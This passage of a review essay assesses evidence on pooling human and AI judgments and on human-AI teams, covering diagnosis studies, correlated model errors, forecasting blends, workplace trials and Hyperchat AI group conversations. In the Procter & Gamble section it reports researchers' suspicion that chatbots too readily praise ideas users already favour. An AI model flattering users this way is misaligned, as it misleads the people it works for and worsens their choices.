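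The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and kept the rest for scoring. Each contributor started with a weight of 1 and, for each case they got right, gained weight equal to the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of five, a contributor gained 0.8 for being the only one with the right answer and nothing if everyone was right. This rewards contributors for knowing what the others don't, which makes sense when errors are correlated. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

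The preprint *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024) gives scores for every combination of models. For each group size, the table below shows the combination that most often had the correct diagnosis among its top five.

| Models pooled | Correct diagnosis in the top five | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| 2 | 69.8% | 48.7% |
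| 3 | 71.3% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 48.6% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 48.2% |

Adding models improved the list of candidate diagnoses, up to about four models, but did not make the correct one more likely to be ranked first. The pool would therefore help a doctor who wants a reminder of what to rule out, but not a patient who wants one answer.

People gained more from pooling. A single physician had the correct diagnosis somewhere on the list in 51% of cases, and five physicians pooled had it in 78%. Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet five pooled physicians did better than five pooled models, at least on this measure. (The researchers could build groups of five only for the 1,928 cases that at least five physicians had diagnosed, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable.)

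Zöller and colleagues report that mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed single physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models, which counts as synergy. Adding one physician improved every model and the pool of all five, with the largest gain for the worst model and the smallest for the best. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

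The explanation is that physicians and models often made different errors. The models' lists lacked the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and five pooled physicians did so 55% to 65% of the time. A single physician listed it 51% of the time overall, so cases that were hard for a model also tended to be hard for a person, but the overlap was far from complete. When both members of a pair were wrong, two models gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. Because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, people and models are more likely to agree on the correct diagnosis than on any particular wrong one.

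The researchers assembled these groups afterwards from stored answers, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the press release for the study, calls them simulated. This matters little for a test of pooling, since the contributors aren't supposed to talk to each other. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Editors picked them partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues say the gains are probably an upper bound on what a clinic would see. The models are also old, all from 2024 or earlier, and a better model would miss fewer diagnoses that a physician could supply.

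### A vote or a piece of advice

Most workplaces show the AI's answer to a person, who then decides, rather than pooling independent answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares that arrangement with a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person works only on the disagreements.

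Across ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, the tree was always more accurate than people advised by an AI, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People with advice changed their minds too rarely. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with it in 71%. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because people with advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the tree gained more when the AI was right than it lost when the AI was wrong.

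The second opinion adds work, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, depending on the dataset. As in the medical study, the researchers recombined stored answers, and several of the AI systems were image classifiers rather than language models.

The tree does not always beat the AI alone, either. Where advised people did worse than the AI, Berger and colleagues found only that the tree narrowed the gap. The reason is the arithmetic of the vote. If people are right 70% of the time and all errors are independent, a majority of two people and an AI beats the AI only while the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. With people who are right 80% of the time, the limit rises to about 94%.

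### Do different models make different mistakes?

Asking another company's model is a cheaper way to get a second opinion, but it works only if the models err differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

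Some of that agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. More worryingly, accurate models' mistakes matched more often than those of inaccurate models, even when the models had different makers and designs. These models are now old, but if the trend has continued, a second model is becoming less useful as a check on the first.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were correlated on 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for pairs of people, from an earlier study, and concludes that the models amount to one oracle with some noise.

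That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0, so two forecasters' errors on the same question can be correlated even if their forecasts are not. If two forecasters knew nothing and their forecasts scattered independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 on questions where half the answers are yes. Averaging their forecasts would be nearly useless because they know nothing, not because they share a blind spot. The human figure may also come from a different kind of question.

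*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same test. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a model was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies. Someone who could always tell which of two answers was right would have scored 78% to 79% with a person and a model, and 75% with two models. These scores are upper limits, since nobody can choose perfectly, but they suggest that people gave a more useful second opinion than another model did.

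Models from different makers are not interchangeable, however. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. Their best team combined two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third-best alone, but dropping it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other. These differences are small, though. The test had 113 questions and no confidence intervals, and the researchers picked the best of 101 possible teams on the same questions they used to score it.

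Douven found a similar pattern by letting an algorithm set the weights for 15 models. The weights correlated with how independent a model's errors were (0.48) but barely with how accurate it was (−0.08). Nine models got negative weights. With only 15 models, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the conclusion of a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), that a weak forecaster with independent errors can add more than a strong but redundant one.

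People's answers stay independent of the models' only if they don't consult the models first. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus forecasts had drifted towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, and found none beyond a general movement towards the truth. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and hard to sway, so the result is weak evidence that other people's answers remain independent.

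### Forecasts from people and models

Forecasting suits a test of pooling, because a model can't have memorised an answer that doesn't exist yet. As Douven recounts, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Schoenegger and colleagues, compared the median forecast of 12 models with that of 925 people on 31 questions in a live tournament, and found the two statistically indistinguishable. With only 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Schoenegger and colleagues also showed models the human median and let them revise their forecasts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that this improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%. So the human crowd had information that the models lacked.

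Later studies mostly report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 94 questions that resolved after all 15 models' training had ended, Douven's plain average of the models scored 0.313, worse than always saying 50%. The best learned weighting scored 0.241. The models had no web access, which is a severe handicap in forecasting. But the human market still had about half the error of the models' average when Douven removed most of its advantage in information by using its price on the date the newest models' training data ended.

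Two studies disagree on whether a weaker AI forecast can improve a good human one. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than the market on heavily traded questions, but combining the two forecasts beat either alone. *ForecastGym* (2026) found the opposite with an average of four models.

| Weight on the models | Weight on the market | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
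| 100% | 0% | 0.219 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.189 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.179 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.176 |

Even a weight of 5% or 10% on the models would not have improved on the market's forecast. The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight, and the curve through these four points rises from the start, so the best weight on the models was zero or below. In terms of the earlier example of a person and a model, the models are now the less accurate forecaster, and their errors were too similar to the market's for blending to help. The AIA system's errors presumably differed enough from the market's, and a forecaster nearly as accurate as the market needs less of a difference. If some traders consult models, the market price isn't a purely human forecast.

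In the tournament to predict the success of new ventures in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the best human expert. Combining the two gave worse predictions than using the model alone, and so did every larger group, including one of all 20 models. Most of these combinations gave good and bad forecasters equal weight, the same mistake that produced the 1.25. But nobody could be sure before the results came in that Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the best, and comparing a pool with the eventual winner leaves out the protection that pooling gives against choosing the wrong forecaster.

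Both problems appear in *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025), which compared groups of two to sixteen respondents. With plain averaging and randomly chosen models, small mixed groups scored between all-human and all-model groups, and caught up with the all-model groups as they grew. Mixed groups of people and the strongest models beat groups of strong models alone. Adding models helped little because their answers were so alike, while adding people kept helping.

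### Whether people still add anything as models improve

A single person's answer should add less as the model improves. Suppose the person's error variance stays at 4 while the model's falls from 1 to 0.25. With independent errors, the best weight on the person and the gain over the model alone both fall from 20% to about 6%. The error correlation at which the person stops helping falls from 0.5 to 0.25, below the 0.41 that *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured on its questions.

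A crowd stays useful for longer than one person as the model improves. If people's errors correlate at 0.2 with one another but not at all with the model's, a very large crowd has an error variance of 0.8. Pooling its answer with the improved model's still gives an error variance 24% lower than the model's alone. That would take many people, and no crowd could achieve it if people and models shared the same blind spots.

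A direct test would keep the same people and questions and swap in successive generations of models. Zöller and colleagues offer a rough version, with five models that differed widely in ability. From the ranges they report, a physician had the correct diagnosis when the worst model's list lacked it in 16% to 21% of all cases, compared with 10% to 13% for the best model. The room for a human contribution was therefore roughly a third to a half smaller with the best model than with the worst. The five models came out at about the same time, so this compares strong and weak models, not old and new ones.

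Results with newer models are similar. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared human-AI combinations with a majority vote over 20 answers from the AI. The combination scored 2.3 percentage points higher than the vote on graduate-level science questions and 1.3 points higher on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. It made almost no difference on tasks where the AI was far better than people or where both did badly.

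On questions with a checkable answer, then, the average person's vote probably adds less as models improve, and will eventually add too little to justify the time it takes to collect. This decline could slow if models increasingly share one another's errors, because an outside view would then be more valuable. It could also slow because people sometimes know things that no model has had a chance to read, which may partly explain the market's lead over the models in *ForecastGym*.

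### Answers that can't be averaged

Pooling avoids nearly all the overhead in the coordination formulas. Ten contributors each send one answer to one place, and none of the 45 pairs has to talk. If everyone works at once, the process takes only as long as the slowest contributor, although the total hours of work grow with every person added. An earlier study of pooled diagnoses, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, recommended the method for medicine partly because it might do well "with little coordination".

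That is also why we can't infer much about projects from these results. Five people can each diagnose the same patient, and a rule can merge their lists of diagnoses in a second. But if five people each design a bridge, an average of their designs probably wouldn't stand. They could vote for one complete design, but that would waste the other four people's work. Combining one person's foundations with another's deck would require somebody to check that the two fit. Contracts, software and long reports have the same problem, because a choice in one part limits what can go in the others. To combine such work, people and models have to see what the others are doing and respond to it.

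## Experiments with people and models working as a team

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to measure how much people and AI gain or lose by working together. To be included, an experiment had to report scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many tested several set-ups, which gave 370 comparisons.

Because the experiments used different scoring systems, the analysis converts every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

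The results varied widely, and much depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. The fake hotel reviews, which the AI judged more accurately alone than with people, belong to the second group. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so people who were worse than the AI could still overrule it.

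This pattern suggests that synergy will become less likely as models improve, because more tasks will fall into the second group, where the AI is stronger than the person. The outlook for augmentation is better, because the gain over people alone was larger in that group, at 0.74.

The kind of task mattered too. On tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, the combination fell short of the better of its two parts by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, it beat the better part by 0.19. Only 34 comparisons involved creating, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can hand over while keeping the parts that need insight. Only three experiments divided a task between people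 and AI in advance, and their average result was positive, but that is too few to show much.

Most of these AI systems predate current language models, since ChatGPT appeared only seven months before the period ended. *AutoAnalysis* later found the same pattern for generative AI, so the age of the systems doesn't explain the result.

A better explanation for the combinations' poor results is that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. On average, synergy was slightly positive with feedback (0.12) and slightly negative without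 it (−0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). This makes sense, since people who never learn the right answer can't tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one.

The evidence that feedback helps is still weak. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 comparisons, and its margin of error includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. Feedback is also slow or absent in much real work. A lawyer, for example, may not find out for years that she approved a bad clause.

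### Doctors with a chatbot

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing combinations of people and AI work. The article recommends randomised experiments that compare people, AI and the two together. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, was an early comparison of this kind with a language model. It gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some had a chatbot as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only the reference sources.

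The chatbot made almost no difference to the physicians' scores. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. Physicians took 519 seconds per case with the chatbot and 565 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

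Physicians' failure to make use of a better diagnostician probably explains part of the chatbot's lead. In *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with an AI that was right adopted its answer only about a third of the time. But the scoring may also exaggerate that lead. Physicians earned marks for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis as well as for the diagnosis itself, and a chatbot will list evidence exhaustively, while a physician in a hurry may not. The chatbot also received cases that somebody had already written up. In a clinic, a person would first have to question and examine the patient.

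Other trials found clearer benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about treating patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each diagnosed three cases. Students with GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. They also did better than the model alone, which counts as synergy, but with only three cases, the model's score depends on very few answers.

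The benefit therefore ranged from about two percentage points for physicians making diagnoses to 45 points for students. Students have more to learn from a model than physicians do, which may explain much of the difference. All three trials used models from 2024 or earlier. A newer model would presumably score higher on its own, but the first trial gives little reason to expect the scores of people using it to rise as much.

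### A colleague, a chatbot or both

The medical trials tested people one at a time. *The Cybernetic Teammate* also tested pairs, in a study of 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, each participant developed an idea for their own part of the business, such as a new product or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges who didn't know how each proposal had been produced scored all 550.

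| Who wrote the proposal | Number of proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above one person alone | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with a chatbot did at least as well as two people without one. The chatbot seems to have supplied some of the expertise that a colleague would have brought. Researchers working alone without the chatbot leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with it the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

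Adding a colleague to someone who had the chatbot raised average quality by only 0.02. Giving the chatbot to a pair raised it by 0.15, which was not statistically significant. Compared with one person working without AI, individuals with AI finished 16.4% sooner and pairs with AI 12.7% sooner. Because a pair takes up two people's time, pairs with AI used about twice as many hours of human work as individuals with AI, for practically the same average quality.

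Pairs with AI produced more of the very best proposals than individuals with AI, but the evidence is only suggestive because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). *The Cybernetic Teammate* treats the result as a sign that teamwork and AI work especially well together. A simpler explanation is that a pair has two people, who could have worked separately with the chatbot and submitted two proposals. If each proposal had an independent 7.7% chance of reaching the top tenth, the chance that at least one did would be 14.8%, almost the same as the pairs' 15%.

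Someone would then have to recognise the better proposal, which is difficult. Each person or pair began with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, and people with AI about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The researchers suspect that chatbots too readily praise whatever idea a person already likes, where a colleague might object. People with AI still developed better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

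The trial found augmentation, but it didn't test the chatbot alone, so we can't tell whether there was synergy. This is a serious gap because the chatbot wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of the final proposals. The judges might have given nearly the same scores to proposals the chatbot wrote by itself.

### Sharing a screen with an agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI a more active role. They built an online workspace where two partners could chat, edit the same text, choose pictures and generate new ones. Each participant worked with either another person or a GPT-4o agent, which could do everything a person could except submit the finished work. The 2,234 paid participants had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report.

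People working with an agent produced 50% more ads per person than people with a human partner. Ju and Aral's totals imply that a person with an agent averaged about 5.8 ads, while two people averaged about 7.6. The human pairs made more ads in the same time but used twice as much human labour. A manager might prefer a human pair to meet a tight deadline but would prefer a person with an agent on a tight budget.

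Independent raters scored the text from person-agent teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the pictures 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in click rate, cost per click or how long readers stayed. The person-agent ads also had more similar text, which could matter to an advertiser who wants to test many different ads.

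Participants with an agent sent 56% more messages than those with a human partner, about 35 each compared with 22. They also made more ads, so both groups sent about six messages per ad. Participants with an agent gave more instructions, spent less of the conversation on rapport and reassurance, and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves.

Friendly conversation was correlated with higher output in human pairs but lower-quality ads in person-agent teams. Ju and Aral didn't randomly assign anyone to be friendly, so the conversation may not have caused either result. For example, struggling with the agent may have led participants to chat or complain more.

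The comparison also leaves out a disadvantage of relying on people, because Ju and Aral excluded the 83 human pairs, about 14% of the total, in which one partner dropped out or timed out. This was reasonable because these pairs never really collaborated, but in a working network somebody would have had to cover for the missing person.

### Adding more members

*The Cybernetic Teammate* provides a small test of how team size affects quality, if the chatbot counts as a member. Adding either a colleague or a chatbot to a person working alone raised average quality significantly, but then adding the other brought a much smaller gain. A team of three is still a very small network, and Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that much of the research on people and machines concerns one person with one system.

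*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) varied team size more systematically, but without any people. In 1,482 sessions, an AI agent worked alone or with one or two simulated human colleagues. One colleague was instructed to act as a data analyst, and the other as a researcher who checks what a question means and whether the evidence supports the answer. The agent and its colleagues all ran on the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, so the results are evidence about how language models work together and only weak evidence about people.

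The teams answered 38 archaeology questions using tables of data. One question asked in which century house sizes and daggers both declined significantly for the second time. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Team | Score with no set procedure | Messages | Score with shared memory and approvals | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | none | not tested | not tested |
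| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.72 | 11 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 12 |
| Agent, data analyst and researcher | 0.63 | 6.1 | 0.76 | 18 |

Without a set procedure, scores fell as the team grew. In one session on the question about daggers, both colleagues contributed, but nobody was assigned to check how the agent identified a decline, and the answer relied on a faulty method. This looks like process loss, since the larger team sent more messages and did more work but gave worse answers.

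Kotalwar and colleagues then had the team members write a shared record, before starting, of who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. The members also decided which steps required a particular colleague's approval. Doing both raised the three-member team's score by 0.13, to 0.76. Teams of three scored 0.69 with only the shared record, and 0.64 with only approvals, which the researchers had assigned in advance.

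These differences are less certain than they look in the table. The scores have standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07, so both the fall from 0.71 to 0.63 and the lead of 0.76 over 0.71 could be due to chance. The gain of 0.13 is somewhat firmer, but it still wouldn't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two scores were independent. Both teams answered the same questions, so the scores aren't quite independent and the true uncertainty may be smaller.

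There is also some doubt about whether the best team beat the single agent. On a separate measure of how well the evidence supported each answer, the single agent scored 0.28 and the three-member team with the procedure scored 0.23. The single agent never had the chance to write down its evidence requirements before starting, so some of the improvement may have come from planning, which one agent can do by itself.

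Real colleagues could do better or worse than the simulated ones. An archaeologist might know something that the model doesn't, whereas copies of one model all start with the same knowledge. But people would take much longer than a model to write and read 18 messages per question, so coordination that took little time in the simulation could take a human team most of an afternoon.

In 2017, the network scientists Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published a study of 4,000 people playing a colouring game in 230 online networks. Each network had 20 positions, and players had to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched. They could see only their own neighbours' choices. In most of the networks, three simple bots took the place of people. When the bots sat in central positions and occasionally chose a colour at random, they cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%.

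The bots knew no more than the people did. They helped because a group can get stuck when everyone has made the best local choice but some colours still clash. A random change can force the neighbours to try something else. Randomness suits this game much better than it would suit a task like drafting a contract. Every network had 20 positions, so the study measured the effect of replacing a few people with bots, not of making a network larger.

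### What short experiments can't show

Random assignment is the great strength of the trials with real people. When one group does better, researchers can be fairly confident that the cause was how the group worked, and not that the keenest or most able people had chosen to use AI. But none of the main trials included every comparison needed to tell whether a hybrid network is worth having.

| Trial | One person | Several people | One person with AI | Several people with AI | AI alone |
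|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians making diagnoses | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Procter & Gamble proposals | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ju and Aral's ads | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Adding the missing groups would have taken fairly little work, especially the last one. Researchers could have collected a hundred proposals from GPT-4 in an afternoon and given them to the same judges.

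Short experiments are also a poor guide to how much work coordination takes. A new team has to work out who knows what, which can take up much of a 40-minute task, while a team that stays together for a year does most of that work once. But short experiments also end before the laborious repairs begin. *The Cybernetic Teammate* acknowledges that one-day online sessions between people who mostly didn't know each other miss the longer coordination problems and repeated rework of ordinary projects. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

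Some effects of AI also don't appear in a team's score. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which pairs of people had to coordinate while remotely driving robotic vehicles, some with automatic help with braking or steering. The researchers followed the drivers over many rounds, including after the help was switched off, and found that the help affected whether people returned each other's concessions, which measuring only how well they drove would have missed.

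The tasks were small as well as short. One person could have written any of the proposals or ads alone, which makes a comparison with individuals possible. But the best reason to use a network is that it can take on work too large or varied for one person, and Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude any task that people or AI couldn't attempt separately. A 40-minute advertising task provides little evidence about whether fifty people and a hundred agents can build an aircraft.

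Even among small teams, a result from one may not apply to another. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers and sorted the teams into five types by who led, who depended on whom and how members communicated. Researchers had used the same term for a person and an AI checking faces at the door of a restricted building and for two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. An AI that helps at the door may not help in the aircraft, where three members must keep one another informed as the situation changes.

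## Large conversations linked by language models

In a ten-minute conversation shared equally, each person speaks for two minutes in a group of five but only twelve seconds in a group of fifty. Typing lets everyone contribute at once, but then each person has to read what the other 49 write. Large groups therefore tend to hold polls, which work with any number of people but collect answers without the reasons behind them. Someone who has spotted why the popular answer is wrong can cast one vote but can't explain the error to the others.

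Thinkscape, the platform from Rosenberg's company Unanimous AI, is meant to preserve the exchange of reasons in large groups. The company calls its method Hyperchat AI or conversational swarm intelligence.

### How Hyperchat AI works

*Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025) describes how the groups exchange points, and the company's forecasting papers explain how the software settles on an answer.

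1. The software divides the participants into groups of four to seven, each with its own chat and its own AI surrogate.
2. Each surrogate reads its group's messages and picks out the main claims and the reasons for them.
3. A matching program keeps track of which points each group has already met. It chooses a new point for each group, preferably one that challenges what most of the group thinks.
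4. The surrogate puts that point to its group in ordinary chat. People agree, object or ignore it, and their replies can travel on to other groups in the same way.
5. Meanwhile, a language model reads everyone's messages and estimates how strongly each person supports each option. When time runs out, the software combines these estimates into one answer.

Nobody casts a final vote. A confident argument for an answer counts for more than a hesitant mention of it, so the result depends partly on how well the model judges people's confidence.

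Splitting a large conversation into small groups removes most of the reading. When 35 people are split into seven groups of five, each person follows four others and a surrogate instead of 34 others, and 70 pairs of people talk directly instead of 595. A loud or early speaker can also directly sway only their own group.

The saving grows with the number of people. In the company's 2026 basketball study, each participant typed about 45 characters, or roughly eight words, a minute. At that rate, 27 people write about 1,100 words in five minutes, which one person could just about read but not answer. In four minutes, 241 people would write about 8,000 words.

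But the relays add delay. In one study they came every 30 to 60 seconds, so a group would hear only five to ten outside points in a five-minute discussion. They can also distort what people said, for example by dropping a qualification or overstating someone's confidence, and the company's studies don't report how often that happens. Even accurate relays give a skewed picture of opinion elsewhere, because the matching program favors points that challenge the group, and points that have already swayed one group are more likely to reach others. This resembles Wentworth's worry that striking but wrong claims will rise through a chain of summaries.

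### A group IQ of 128

Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, gave groups of about 35 people an IQ test called Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each question shows a pattern of shapes with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks that piece from eight options. The participants came from a commercial panel and received a small fee. Thinkscape split each group into seven subgroups of five, which had up to four minutes per question. Another 35 people took the test alone.

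| Who answered | Correct answers | "IQ" |
|---|---|---|
| Average person alone | 45.7% | 100 |
| Simulated vote of people who had worked alone | 64.1% | 115 |
| Linked groups | 80.5% | 128 |

On the harder half of the questions, people answering alone got 29.5% right and the linked groups got 70.1%. The discussions seem to have changed people's minds. On one question, a wrong answer had the most support at first, and the right one took a lasting lead only after 106 seconds.

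The IQ figures come from the usual formula:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (X − μ) / σ

X is the score to convert, μ is the average score of the people who worked alone (45.7%), and σ is the standard deviation of their scores (18.6 points). The linked groups scored 34.8 points above the average, which is 1.87 standard deviations, and 15 times 1.87 is 28.

The arithmetic is right, but the result isn't an IQ in the ordinary sense, because the formula compares a group's score with individuals' scores. An ordinary IQ shows how a person ranks among other people, but this one doesn't show how the group ranks among other groups. The same formula gives even the simulated vote an IQ of 115, although none of the people in it spoke to each other.

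The scale also rests on just 35 people, whose average score the researchers set to an IQ of 100. If those people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 18.6, the linked groups' IQ would have been 135. On the scale the study used, a perfect score gives an IQ of 144, so no system could score higher, however intelligent it was. And because the study used only one kind of puzzle, it can't show whether linked groups have a general ability like the c-factor.

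The 16-point lead over the simulated vote is more interesting than the IQ result, but the vote was a weak baseline. It took the most popular answer in each of six small groups and then the most popular of those six answers, so a group split three to two counted as much as a unanimous one. It also ignored how sure people were.

More importantly, the researchers didn't test groups of five that talked without surrogates. Someone who sees the pattern in a Raven's puzzle can usually show it to the others. Suppose each person has an independent 29.5% chance of solving a hard question, and one solver is enough to convince a group. Groups of five would then get 83% of the hard questions right, more than the groups of 35 did. Real groups of five would do worse, because people tend to find the same questions hard and some of the correct answers behind the 29.5% figure were lucky guesses. Still, the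 linked groups' high score may have come more from talking in groups of five than from linking all 35 people.

### Where the figure of 250 people comes from

In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) say earlier work has shown that up to 250 people can hold a productive conversation through Hyperchat AI. The claim seems to rest on the gumball study, in which 241 people in 47 groups had four minutes to discuss one photograph of a jar.

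Rosenberg and colleagues report that the average person working alone was wrong by 55%, the average of everyone's answers by 25%, and the linked conversation by 12%. GPT-4 was wrong by 42%, but it made only one estimate and had to guess the size of the jar. The people chose from ten options that were based on other people's earlier guesses, a hint that GPT-4 apparently didn't have.

One good estimate of one jar could easily be luck. It is also doubtful that the 241 people were fully in one conversation, because each surrogate passed points to a neighbouring group. If each relay took at least 30 seconds, an idea could have passed along a chain of at most eight groups before time ran out. The study shows that software can run 47 linked chats and get an answer from them, but not that most participants heard the best arguments.

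The other evidence on large groups is no stronger. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (2023), 81 voters from one American party settled on a preferred candidate within six minutes and gave more than 200 reasons, but the choice has no correct answer. Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, says that Thinkscape supports up to 400 people at once and that groups of groups could raise that limit much further. These claims are about the software's capacity and don't show how well 400 people would think.

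### Picking teams and predicting games

Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, tested groups on a task that is hard to do by voting. Each week for 11 weeks, 25 to 30 fans chose five players for a fantasy football team, which scores points according to how its players do in real games. The budget was fixed, so choosing an expensive quarterback left less money for the other players.

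The linked groups' teams averaged 86.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the median individual's team. A team of the most popular choices for each position averaged 74.2, so pooling individual choices did worse than a typical person. This is probably the best evidence in the company's studies that discussion helps, because people could weigh the choices against each other. But about a third of the individual teams beat the group's, and participants had already practised by choosing a team alone.

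In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had groups of about 24 baseball fans predict the winners of 59 games, with five minutes for each. They counted a forecast as "high confidence" if the group expected a team to win by at least 1.5 runs.

| Forecasts | Games | Correct | Expected from betting odds |
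|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 27 | 78% | 57% |
| Low confidence | 32 | 41% | 53% |
| All | 59 | 58% | 55% |

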